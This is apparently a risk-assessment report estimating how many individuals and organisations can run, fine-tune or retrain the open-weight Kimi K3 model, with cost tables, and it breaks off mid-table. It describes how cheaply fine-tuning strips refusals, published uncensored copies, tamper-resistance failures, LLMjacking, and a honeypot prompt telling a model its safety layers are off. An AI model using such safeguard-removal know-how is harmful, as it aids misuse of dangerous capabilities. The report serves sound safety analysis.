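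Fine-tuning can make a model do something it is already capable of but would otherwise refuse or fail to do. It can also teach the model something new, which is usually much harder.

Fireworks' demonstrations are examples of the easier task. In one, K3 had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could already add and multiply, and within about ten training steps it learned to keep going until it hit the target. In the other, K3 had to cross a grid without stepping into a hole. It went from succeeding about half the time to almost every time. Fireworks recommends adapters for changing behaviour and style, and full fine-tuning for teaching a new language or domain. Refusing harmful requests is a behaviour, so an adapter should be enough to remove refusals.

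The best public evidence on adding dangerous abilities comes from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who could not have built gpt-oss from scratch but had strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars. At the median price, $1 million rents 64 B300s for about ten weeks.

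The researchers also trained the refusals out of one version, which then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues say this needed only mild tuning, and they devote most of the paper to a harder problem.

For biology, the researchers trained the model further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. The fine-tuned model was still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

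The trained gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger than other open-weight models of the time. It was about level with Kimi K2 on laboratory knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 at finding mistakes in protocols, and clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting experiments. The comparison favours gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't give the other models the same training.

Training the model for hacking achieved even less. The researchers used 264 exercises from hacking contests, reserving the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on that test rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach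 too soon, which more hacking exercises would not obviously fix.

The hacking results differed from the biology results because most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither change could help much with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, but it invited outside criticism, including from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. OpenAI had still not published clear criteria for what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. When it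 released gpt-oss, OpenAI reported that its safety advisers had concluded the trained model didn't reach that level. Outsiders can't fully check this judgment without clear criteria.

METR also points out that the study excluded better-resourced actors. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, and an attacker could then use abilities they could not have afforded to add themselves.

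Moonshot's much broader training for K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on exploits, a far larger gain than OpenAI got from its hacking exercises. The models and tests differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But an outsider trying to add hacking ability would probably get a result closer to OpenAI's, unless they could pay for a programme more like Moonshot's.

### What removing safeguards takes

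Removing refusals from smaller models has been cheap for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for under 20 cents. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Qi and colleagues' method also worked on a closed model, through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, so the weakness isn't unique to open weights. However, a developer can shut down such a service.

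These figures understate the cost for a giant model. Training cost per token rises roughly with the number of active parameters, and K3 has about 15 times as many as a typical 7-billion-parameter research model. The minimum hardware also costs far more. One B300 node costs about $1,800 a day, and someone setting up the software for the first time will probably lose some of that day to errors. A reasonable guess is that a skilled person would spend a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and someone who has to learn along the way perhaps ten times that.

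An attacker who wants to use K3 for hacking might not need to fine-tune it. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations in their tests, which took place before Moonshot published the weights. If no fine-tuning is needed, anyone who can run K3 privately can also misuse it for hacking. The institutes tested only cybersecurity, so K3 may be more likely to refuse to help with biological weapons.

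### Modified copies

Most actors don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because one published copy is enough for everyone who can run the original.

The chance that somebody publishes one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

Here F is the number of actors able to make a working modified copy, and p is the chance that any one of them makes and publishes one. If p is half a percent, the chance that at least one actor publishes a copy is 99 percent with 1,000 capable actors, 39 percent with 100, and 5 percent with ten. The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, which isn't quite true because some will hold back once somebody else has published. That doesn't matter here because the formula gives only the chance that at least one copy appears.

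People routinely publish copies of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports "thousands" of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Gomes cites a figure of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025, so models fine-tuned this way are probably well under one percent of the total.

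Casper and colleagues don't break down their figure by the size of the original model. Most of the copies probably derive from small models, which are cheap to modify and which far more people can run. Of three "uncensored" models that Wallace and colleagues cite as examples, two have 8 and 14 billion parameters. The third is Perplexity's version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, which the company made mainly to remove Chinese political censorship, not to help with dangerous requests. But one publisher has uploaded a modified copy of Kimi K3, one of the largest releases, that by the publisher's own account refuses far less and keeps the original's abilities.

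A better breakdown by size is possible, because existing methods can reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights and could show how many unguarded copies come from the largest releases. Checking whether each copy works as described would take much more work. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, and note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

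Somewhat fewer actors will be able to use a model with its safeguards removed than can run the model, because some won't find a copy and others won't trust it. Whoever altered the weights could have made the model worse or hidden harmful behaviour in it, so a careful criminal might prefer to start from the developer's own files. However, a hosting company could offer a modified copy to customers with no hardware, which would push the number of users above the number who can run the model. The number who can run it is therefore a reasonable compromise estimate.

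Published copies are more likely to spread models that comply with harmful requests than models with new dangerous abilities. A team that spends $1 million teaching a model something dangerous may prefer to keep it private because it is a valuable product. But METR's example of a biology company releasing its work shows that we can't rely on teams to do this, and one such release would increase the number of actors with a dangerous model just as releasing a copy without safeguards would.

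### Making models harder to modify

Developers can try to train a model to be tamper-resistant, meaning that further training won't easily undo its safeguards, but progress has been poor. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers used fewer than 100 training examples to reverse methods that try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. It calls safety techniques for open-weight models "immature".

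Casper and colleagues find that designers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other people test them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one step usually uses several examples, but outside testers have consistently broken defences that looked strong to their inventors. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which a commercial developer won't accept.

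Even a much stronger defence would be cheap to overcome. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Fine-tuning K3 would cost more. At Fireworks' rate of $65 for 20 steps, a thousand steps would cost about $3,250, though steps vary a lot in length. That would discourage an individual who wanted a private copy for casual use, but once one person has paid and published the result, everyone else can download it.

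Tamper resistance would reduce the number of actors with an unguarded model only if nobody willing to publish one could remove the safeguards. In the example above, cutting the number of capable actors from 1,000 to 100 still leaves a 39 percent chance that someone publishes a copy. A weaker defence can delay publication, which may be useful if other protections need a few months to catch up, but none of the methods that Casper and colleagues review would delay it that long.

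Developers also rarely report testing their models with malicious fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model is trained. If an attacker later removes the filtered model's refusals, the model will comply with dangerous requests but lack the knowledge to fulfill them. Restoring that knowledge is harder than removing refusals because it requires suitable data and someone able to judge that data.

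Bengio and colleagues report evidence that filtering training data prevents misuse more robustly than later training. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when the developer removes material on a whole field of science, and does little to prevent simple behaviours such as writing offensive text. One filtering method they describe used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, but removed many harmless documents.

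OpenAI got less encouraging results after cutting several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not gone through this reduction. The two models then performed about equally well on biology. This is evidence against halving the data but not against removing all of it, because the remaining half may contain most of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker may not gain much by putting the data back, since halving it made so little difference.

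Filtering has another weakness, especially for agents. A model that was never trained on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, and models increasingly search the web themselves. A model without this training may be worse at finding and judging sources, as laypeople are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

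Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because a model needs much of it to write and repair ordinary software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data and reinforcement-learning exercises from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding. This lowered the exploit score from 90.5 to 81.0 percent.

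The filtered model therefore fails on 19 percent of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. An attacker can retry after a failure, so the filter's effect depends on why the model fails. If every failure were random, the filtered model would need an average of 1.23 attempts per success and the unfiltered one 1.10, a difference of about 12 percent. If the extra failures came from gaps in the model's knowledge, retrying wouldn't help, and the filter would protect some software completely. The two scores alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

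No one has published a test of whether fine-tuning can restore the lost 9.5 points, either. There are good reasons to think it could. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking probably remains in the weights, and the filtering affected mainly the later training. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent, so a model of this design can reach that level. An outsider lacks the removed data and exercises, but hacking contests provide a public substitute for some of them.

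The main reason to doubt that fine-tuning would help K3.1 Pro is OpenAI's result, in which training on 264 contest exercises gave gpt-oss no clear improvement. But gpt-oss was a much weaker model with mostly general problems, while K3.1 Pro is already a capable agent that lacks a specific kind of practice. A professional team with the budget in OpenAI's study could probably recover most of the difference and then publish the result. A hobbyist training an adapter on a few public exercises probably couldn't recover that much. Neither has much reason to try, since switching to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash makes up about half the loss without any training.

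## A worked estimate for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters

The figures below illustrate the method by applying the counting formula to Kimi K3 as of early December 2026. The prices and the number of software developers come from published sources, but most of the shares are guesses, because there is no good count of machine-learning engineers, let alone of people who have served a model across several GPUs. Readers who disagree with a guess can replace it and redo the multiplication.

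### The starting population

The shakiest step in the BLOOM estimate was Cottier's scaling up from American graduates to the whole world. A worldwide count of developers avoids that step. SlashData questions more than 10,000 developers in each survey and calibrates the answers against employment statistics and activity on sites such as GitHub. It says it measures where developers live instead of assuming that other regions resemble the US and the EU (SlashData, 2025).

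SlashData estimated that there were 47.2 million developers at the start of 2025, of whom 36.5 million were professionals (Bilic Arar, *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*). JetBrains counts far fewer professionals, with 19.6 million in 2024 (*Developer Ecosystem*) and 20.8 million in 2025. The two firms probably define "professional" differently.

The estimate starts with 36.5 million developers and treats it as uncertain by a factor of 1.75 either way. That range covers JetBrains' figure and SlashData's latest total of 48.4 million, which includes amateurs. The estimate still leaves out some capable people, such as scientists and system administrators who don't think of themselves as developers.

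For most levels, the estimated number of organisations is the number of suitably skilled developers divided by ten. This assumes that an organisation with at least one such developer has ten on average. That average is a guess, uncertain by a factor of three.

Training that adds new abilities depends more on money than on headcount. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a Hugging Face report on the cost of AI, puts the computing cost of training a mid-sized language model at $1 million to $20 million. According to the report, "hundreds if not thousands" of companies probably have similar software investments on their books already. The estimate here uses 2,000 such companies, a figure uncertain by a factor of four, and assumes that 15 percent of them have or could hire a team able to retrain K3.

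### The estimate

In the table, "×3" after a number means the true value could be anywhere from a third of that number to three times it. Each share applies to the people who met the conditions in the rows above it.

| | Hosted access | Slow private running | Private running at useful speed | Fine-tuning with adapters | Training that adds new abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money required | $10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
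| Skill required | Sends requests from a program | Installs unfamiliar software from a guide | Serves a model across eight GPUs | Also operates existing training software | Retrains the whole model and judges the data |
| Access required | An account with any host | None beyond buying a computer | A GPU rental firm | A GPU rental firm | At least 64 GPUs for weeks |
| Time required | An hour | A month of evenings | A month of evenings | Three months of evenings | Six months full-time |
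| **Individuals** | | | | | |
| Starting population | 36.5 million (×1.75) | 36.5 million (×1.75) | 36.5 million (×1.75) | 36.5 million (×1.75) | 36.5 million (×1.75) |
| Share with the skill | 100% | 30% (×3) | 3% (×5) | 0.5% (×6) | 0.02% (×5) |
| Share with the money | 100% | 30% (×3) | 50% (×2) | 25% (×3) | 1% (×5) |
| Share with access | 90% (×1.1) | 100% | 80% (×1.25) | 80% (×1.25) | 80% (×1.25) |
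| Share with the time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% (×2) | 30% (×2) |
| Low result | 19 million | 630,000 | 69,000 | 1,800 | 2 |
| Central result | 33 million | 3.3 million | 440,000 | 18,000 | 18 |
| High result | 58 million | 17 million | 2.8 million | 180,000 | 200 |
| **Organisations** | | | | | |
| Number with the skill | 3.7 million | 1.1 million | 110,000 | 18,000 | 300 |
| Share with the money | 100% | 90% (×1.1) | 90% (×1.1) | 80% (×1.25) | Already included |
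| Share with access | 90% (×1.1) | 100% | 80% (×1.25) | 80% (×1.25) | 80% (×1.25) |
| Low result | 950,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 1,300 | 33 |
| Central result | 3.3 million | 990,000 | 79,000 | 12,000 | 240 |
| High result | 11 million | 5.2 million | 610,000 | 110,000 | 1,700 |

For individuals running K3 at useful speed, the central result is:

36.5 million × 3% × 50% × 80% = 438,000

The low and high results treat the errors in the inputs as independent. On a logarithmic scale, the four factors of 1.75, 5, 2 and 1.25 combine to:

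exp √(0.56² + 1.61² + 0.69² + 0.22²) ≈ 6.4

Dividing 438,000 by 6.4 gives 69,000, and multiplying it by 6.4 gives 2.8 million. If all four guesses were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, the factor would be 22 instead of 6.4.

The individual and organisation results shouldn't be added together, because both depend on many of the same engineers. The hosted figure covers only developers who would connect their own programs to K3. Including everyone who could type a question into a website would make it much higher, but no safety measure is likely to depend on that larger number.

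### Reasons for the assumptions

The 3 percent skill share means that 1.1 million developers could serve K3 on an eight-GPU node within a month. The published instructions support a number this large. Moonshot AI's page for K3 gives two short commands, one to install vLLM and one to start the server, and vLLM publishes settings for an eight-GPU node. But Moonshot's commands don't split the model across GPUs, and the person who tried 16 H200s ran into a serious bug. A month leaves time to solve such problems, but many developers would give up.

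The central result is close to the 480,000 that Cottier's method gives when both of its 1 percent guesses are raised to 10 percent. Both numbers depend on guesses about how common the same skill is, so their closeness is not independent support for the result.

A budget of $5,000 pays for nearly three days on a B300 node at the median price. Half of the skilled developers might be able to spend that on a project of their own. The share is lower for running the model slowly in private, at 30 percent, because that group is ten times larger and includes many people with lower pay. In much of the world, $5,000 is several months' income for a programmer.

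The $20,000 for adapters would rent a B300 node for about 11 days, which allows for a person who learns by making mistakes. The $1 million for new abilities matches the budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Very few people with the skills for such work could pay for it themselves, and most of those who could are founders and early employees of AI companies. The count of 18 individuals therefore matters much less than the count of 240 organisations.

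The access share is 80 percent because rental firms turn away some customers and run out of GPUs. NVIDIA's quota on Chinese customers has little effect on this share, because people in China can look for machines without NVIDIA chips. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both announced support for K3 on Chinese hardware the day it was released.

### Which inputs matter most

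Changing one input at a time, across its full range, shows how much each result depends on it.

| Level | Most influential input for individuals | Result across that input's range | Most influential input for organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Number of developers | 19 million to 57 million | Skilled developers per organisation |
| Slow private running | Skill and money, equally | 1.1 million to 9.9 million | Skill and skilled developers per organisation, equally |
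| Private running at useful speed | Skill | 88,000 to 2.2 million | Skill |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | Skill | 3,000 to 110,000 | Skill |
| Training that adds new abilities | Skill and money, equally | 4 to 88 | Number of companies with the money and share with a team, equally |

Measured by squared logarithms, skill accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty in the number of individuals who can run K3 at useful speed. A better count of developers would hardly narrow the estimate. The most useful evidence would come from a trial that gave ordinary developers a rented node each and a month to make K3 work. Even with only 50 participants, the trial would replace the skill estimate, which is the worst guess in the table, with a measurement.

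The choice of threshold can matter more than any of these inputs. Running K3 for a whole year would cost about $350,000. If one in 200 skilled developers could pay that, the central result would fall from 440,000 individuals to 4,400. Running the smallest compressed version for an afternoon costs little more than $100. If 95 percent of skilled developers could pay that, the result would rise to about 830,000.

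### The effect of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that writes commands, runs them on a computer, reads the results and tries again. Someone who can't set up K3 might have an agent do it, and the agent could run on a hosted copy of K3. The host would have little reason to refuse, because deploying an open-weight model is ordinary work.

Agents are already fairly good at this kind of task. Terminal-Bench tests them on command-line tasks, and Moonshot AI lists a score of 88.3 for K3 on version 2.1. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on the newer version 4.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent.

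The same article describes results from Agent Arena, which ranks models using people's real sessions with agents. K3 was 4.5 percent worse than the average model at running commands reliably, while K3.1 Pro was 7.9 percent better. K3.1 Pro's ranking is based on more than 17,500 sessions.

None of these tests measures how often an agent can deploy a giant model on a rented cluster. Deployment is easier than many benchmark tasks in one respect, because the agent can easily check whether the server gives sensible answers and keep trying if it doesn't. But the agent may hit an undocumented bug, and each hour of failed attempts on a B300 node costs about $75.

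Training is harder to delegate to an AI agent. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can improve small models through further training, K3 scored only 36.6. A training run can also finish without an error message and still produce a worse model, so the user needs to know how to check the result.

The next table relaxes the skill condition on the following assumptions:

- For slow private running, the share with the skill doubles to 60 percent. The share of them with the money falls to 25 percent.
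- For private running at useful speed, 30 percent of developers can direct an agent, and 70 percent of those eventually succeed, so 21 percent pass. The share with the money falls from 50 to 30 percent.
- For adapters, the share with the skill triples to 1.5 percent. The share with the money falls to 20 percent, and the share with enough time rises to 70 percent because the agent does some of the work.
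- For training that adds new abilities, nothing changes.

| Level | Individuals, unaided | Individuals with an agent | Organisations, unaided | Organisations with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow private running | 3.3 million | 5.5 million | 990,000 | 2.0 million |
| Private running at useful speed | 440,000 | 1.8 million | 79,000 | 550,000 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 18,000 | 61,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
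| Training that adds new abilities | 18 | 18 | 240 | 240 |

At useful speed, agents raise the share of developers with the skill sevenfold, but the number of capable individuals rises only fourfold because the newly included people are less likely to have $5,000 to spare. The number of capable organisations rises sevenfold, since almost any organisation can pay that much. Agents therefore help small companies and groups more than they help individuals.

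The table also keeps the starting population at 36.5 million developers, which makes less sense as agents improve. Someone who has never programmed but can follow an agent's instructions might eventually do as well as a developer. The estimate would then have to include anyone who could afford the work and find a rental firm willing to accept them, whether or not they were developers.

The last row stays the same because outsiders most lack $1 million, suitable data and the judgment to tell whether the training worked, and agents don't supply these. Of the estimate's assumptions, this is the most likely to become wrong over time.

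### Checking against downloads and hosts

The number of people observed running K3 is only a minimum for the number able to run it, since most people who could run it have no reason to. An estimate below that minimum is too low, but an estimate above it could still be wrong.

Download counts are a weak check on the number of actors. SlashData avoids them in its estimates because one developer can generate many downloads. In August 2025, KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reported more than 400,000 downloads of Kimi K2's main version in a month. If each had been a full copy of 1.09 TB, Hugging Face would have sent out more than 430 million gigabytes, so most of the downloads probably included only small files.

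The official download count can also be too low. People have uploaded their own copies of Moonshot AI's K3 to Hugging Face, and the official count doesn't include downloads of those copies. It also leaves out downloads from other sites and copies shared between colleagues inside a company.

Differences in downloads between versions are more informative than totals. In November 2025, Moonshot's Hugging Face collection for Kimi K2 showed 220,000 downloads for the version trained to reason and only 4,700 for the base model. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it mainly interests people who want to train or study it. The base model accounted for about 1.4 percent of the downloads of the four K2 versions. This share understates interest in training, because anyone who wants to remove a finished model's refusals would start from that model.

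A waiting list comes closer to a count of people. About seven hours before K3's release, Moonshot AI's page showed 1,821 people waiting for the weights. Half an hour before the release, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting. This is far below the low estimate of 69,000 individuals for useful speed, but the list counts only interested people who saw the page, and many of them had no plan to run the model.

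The companies that sell access to K3 can certainly run it. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support on release day, and Doubleword, NVIDIA and K3's developer, Moonshot AI, also offer it. Featherless sells access with a context of about 32,000 tokens, although K3 can handle a million. The release-day announcements also named some products that use K3, such as the programming tool Cursor, but these may rely on someone else's servers.

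Known hosts therefore set a minimum of roughly ten organisations, which is too far below the low estimate of 10,000 to test it much. Few companies have a reason to become public hosts, and K3's licence requires the larger ones to make a deal with Moonshot first.

### Checking against exposed servers

Security researchers scan the internet for model servers left open to the public. Most scans look for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting can open it to everyone, and it doesn't require a password.

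The results vary widely with the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in one day, then cut the number to about 10,600 after removing machines that looked like decoys. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated a search that had found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and found more than 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising them.

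*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the variation. Daily scans of the internet over a year found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. A total collected over many months therefore greatly exceeds the number of servers running at once, and a server that changes its address can be counted several times.

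The data on model size are the more useful part of these surveys. In SentinelLABS' data, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common and appeared on 26 percent of hosts. Censys found that only 0.07 percent of running models took up more than 500 GB, as even the smallest compressed version of K3 does. If each of the 10,600 servers ran one model, about seven would have been running a model that large.

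Leaving a server open is a mistake that most owners avoid. If 1 percent of owners with models this large had left them open, seven exposed servers would imply about 700 in total. The total would be 7,000 if the share were 0.1 percent and 70 if it were 10 percent. These figures describe actual use of giant models in September 2025, before K3 existed. All three totals are below the low estimate of 10,000 capable organisations, so they give no reason to think it is too low.

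Such scans would also miss most private copies of K3. At release, Ollama offered K3 only through its cloud, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. People with their own clusters would more likely use vLLM or SGLang, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to other serving programs. An Ollama server that lists K3 also might not store it, because Ollama can pass requests to a model in the cloud (*OllamaDrama*, 2026).

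Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reported in October that Censys had found 63 percent more AI-related infrastructure open to the internet than nine months earlier. Some of that increase could come from better scanning, and AI infrastructure includes much more than model servers.

### Criminal and state use of open models

Criminals use open-weight models, but the published evidence mostly concerns small models and machines the criminals don't own. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. That is about 0.1 percent of the hosts surveyed, but the researchers could see the instructions on only some of them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models modified to remove refusals circulate in underground communities.

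Some attackers take over exposed servers instead of paying for their own, a practice known as LLMjacking. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent, built by attackers, that takes control of exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

The security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November and found traces of outsiders on 54.8 percent of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). That share probably overstates serious misuse, because the traces on 3,091 servers included odd model names such as "verif_sys", which look more like marks left by automated scanners than signs of regular use.

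An experiment with decoy servers supports the same conclusion. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 680 of the addresses (6 percent) sent requests for a model to generate text. Most requests checked which models and software versions were available. One of the other requests told the model that it was an attack tool with every safety layer switched off.

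*Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the non-profit Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking tools in November. Professional security testers also use such tools, so the number of criminals using them could be much lower than 4,200. It could also be higher, because a careful criminal wouldn't leave a tool exposed.

The estimate leaves out attackers who get around the money condition by stealing computing power. For K3 the effect should be small, because so few exposed servers have enough memory to hold the model. A stolen password for a cloud account with access to large GPU nodes would be more useful, though the unexpected bill would eventually alert the owner.

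Evidence that states use AI models comes mainly from closed models. SentinelLABS notes that leading AI companies have reported state-sponsored groups using their hosted services. No hosting company would see a government running K3 in its own data centre, so the lack of similar reports about K3 is weak evidence that states aren't using it. Most governments with a serious cyber programme could surely pay for a node and find someone to operate it.

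### Which level matters for which harm

Among the estimates for individuals, the widest range is for training that adds new abilities, which between 2 and 200 people could do. This uncertainty doesn't matter for many harms, because the released model, or a much smaller one, can already do what the attacker wants. Someone sending fraudulent emails in bulk doesn't need K3, so better estimates of who can run it wouldn't help assess that risk.

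Some misuse needs only a few answers that a host would refuse to give. Someone could get those answers by running a private copy without safeguards, even slowly. At one token a second, a 10,000-token answer takes just under three hours. The relevant number for this kind of misuse is therefore the 3.3 million individuals who could run K3 slowly. That estimate depends most on how many people can follow a guide and how many have a few thousand dollars.

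An agent that attacks computer networks needs thousands of steps, so running the model at a useful speed matters more. But the central estimate of 440,000 individuals is too low for this use, because GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking and needs only half as many GPUs as K3 when both run on H200s.

A hundredfold range for adapters makes little difference, because someone has already published a modified copy of K3 that reportedly refuses far less, and everyone who can run the original can run that copy.

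Uncertainty about how many organisations can retrain K3 matters a great deal if the danger is an ability that K3 lacks. Suppose each capable organisation had a 0.1 percent chance of adding that ability and publishing the result. The chance that at least one publishes a dangerous version would be 3 percent with 33 organisations, 21 percent with 240 and 82 percent with 1,700. Finding out how many teams can retrain a model of this size would then be far more useful than a better count of the people who can run it.

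## How the number of capable actors changes over time

The estimates for Kimi K3 describe December 2026. Whether the numbers will be higher or lower in a year depends on what an analyst holds fixed, and arguments about open weights often mix up three questions:

1. How many actors can run one particular model, such as K3?
2. How many can reach one particular level of ability, using any model?
3. How many can run the best open-weight model of the day?

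The number of actors able to run K3 will probably rise slowly. The number able to run a model as capable as K3 is now should rise much faster, because smaller models catch up. The number able to run the best open model could rise or fall, because the largest releases keep growing.

### One fixed model

Computing gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the performance of machine-learning GPUs per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, the price of hardware equivalent to a $540,000 B300 node would take more than 13 years to fall to $5,000. Low-precision number formats raised performance by up to another factor of ten, but K3 already stores most of its weights at 4 bits, so it can gain little more from them.

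Trends like this usually track arithmetic speed, but running K3 mainly requires memory. Epoch AI, for example, measures chip performance per dollar as processing speed divided by inflation-adjusted price. Newer chips have improved more for inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. But these figures describe the world's total capacity, and the gain may not lower prices for customers. Rental prices rose sharply in 2026, so the number of people who could afford to run a given model may have fallen for a while.

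Skill limits the K3 count more than price does. The worked estimate assumes that half of the people with the skill to run K3 at useful speed can already pay for it, so free hardware would at most double the count from 440,000 individuals to about 880,000. Coding agents alone raised the estimate to 1.8 million. Updates to serving programs also add capable people when they fix a bug like the one on the H200s, even if prices stay the same. These updates can arrive days apart, so SemiAnalysis reruns its inference benchmark every night.

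These counts don't account for actors competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the world's stock at the end of 2025 at 1.9 million GB200 GPUs and 1.5 million GB300s, together about 40 percent of global computing supply. If a copy of K3 needs 16 GB200s or eight GB300s, as with the B200 and B300, those chips could hold about 300,000 copies at once. So the 440,000 individuals couldn't all run K3 on them at the same time, even if nobody else used the chips. This limit is loosening quickly, since the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

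### One fixed level of ability

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one gaming GPU lag the best models in the world by 6 to 12 months. One such GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, then cost under $2,500. Epoch fitted a trend line to the best scores of each group and measured the average time gap between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
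| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers people prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |

The four results aren't independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the first two tests. In one example of the pattern from the data, OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent. It was also within two points of o1 on MMLU-Pro and within one on the Artificial Analysis index.

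Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since it is harder to tune a model to people's preferences than to a published set of questions. But small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena and the best models 80, so the gap there was closing.

The size limit also depends on how much the model writes. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 2 GB for overhead and 6.6 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token context. On a 32 GB card, that leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GB of cache, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the cache.

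More recent scores suggest that small models have kept up with large ones. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one number. Alibaba released two Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026. The one with 397 billion parameters scored 146.1 and the one with 35 billion scored 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Epoch rated the hosted versions, so a copy compressed to 4 bits to fit on a gaming GPU could do a little worse.

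### How long one hardware barrier lasted

The worked example below uses the level of ability that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025, about 142 points on the same index. Its data-centre GPU prices are implied by imec's study.

| Date | Model | ECI score | Total parameters | Hardware for private running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
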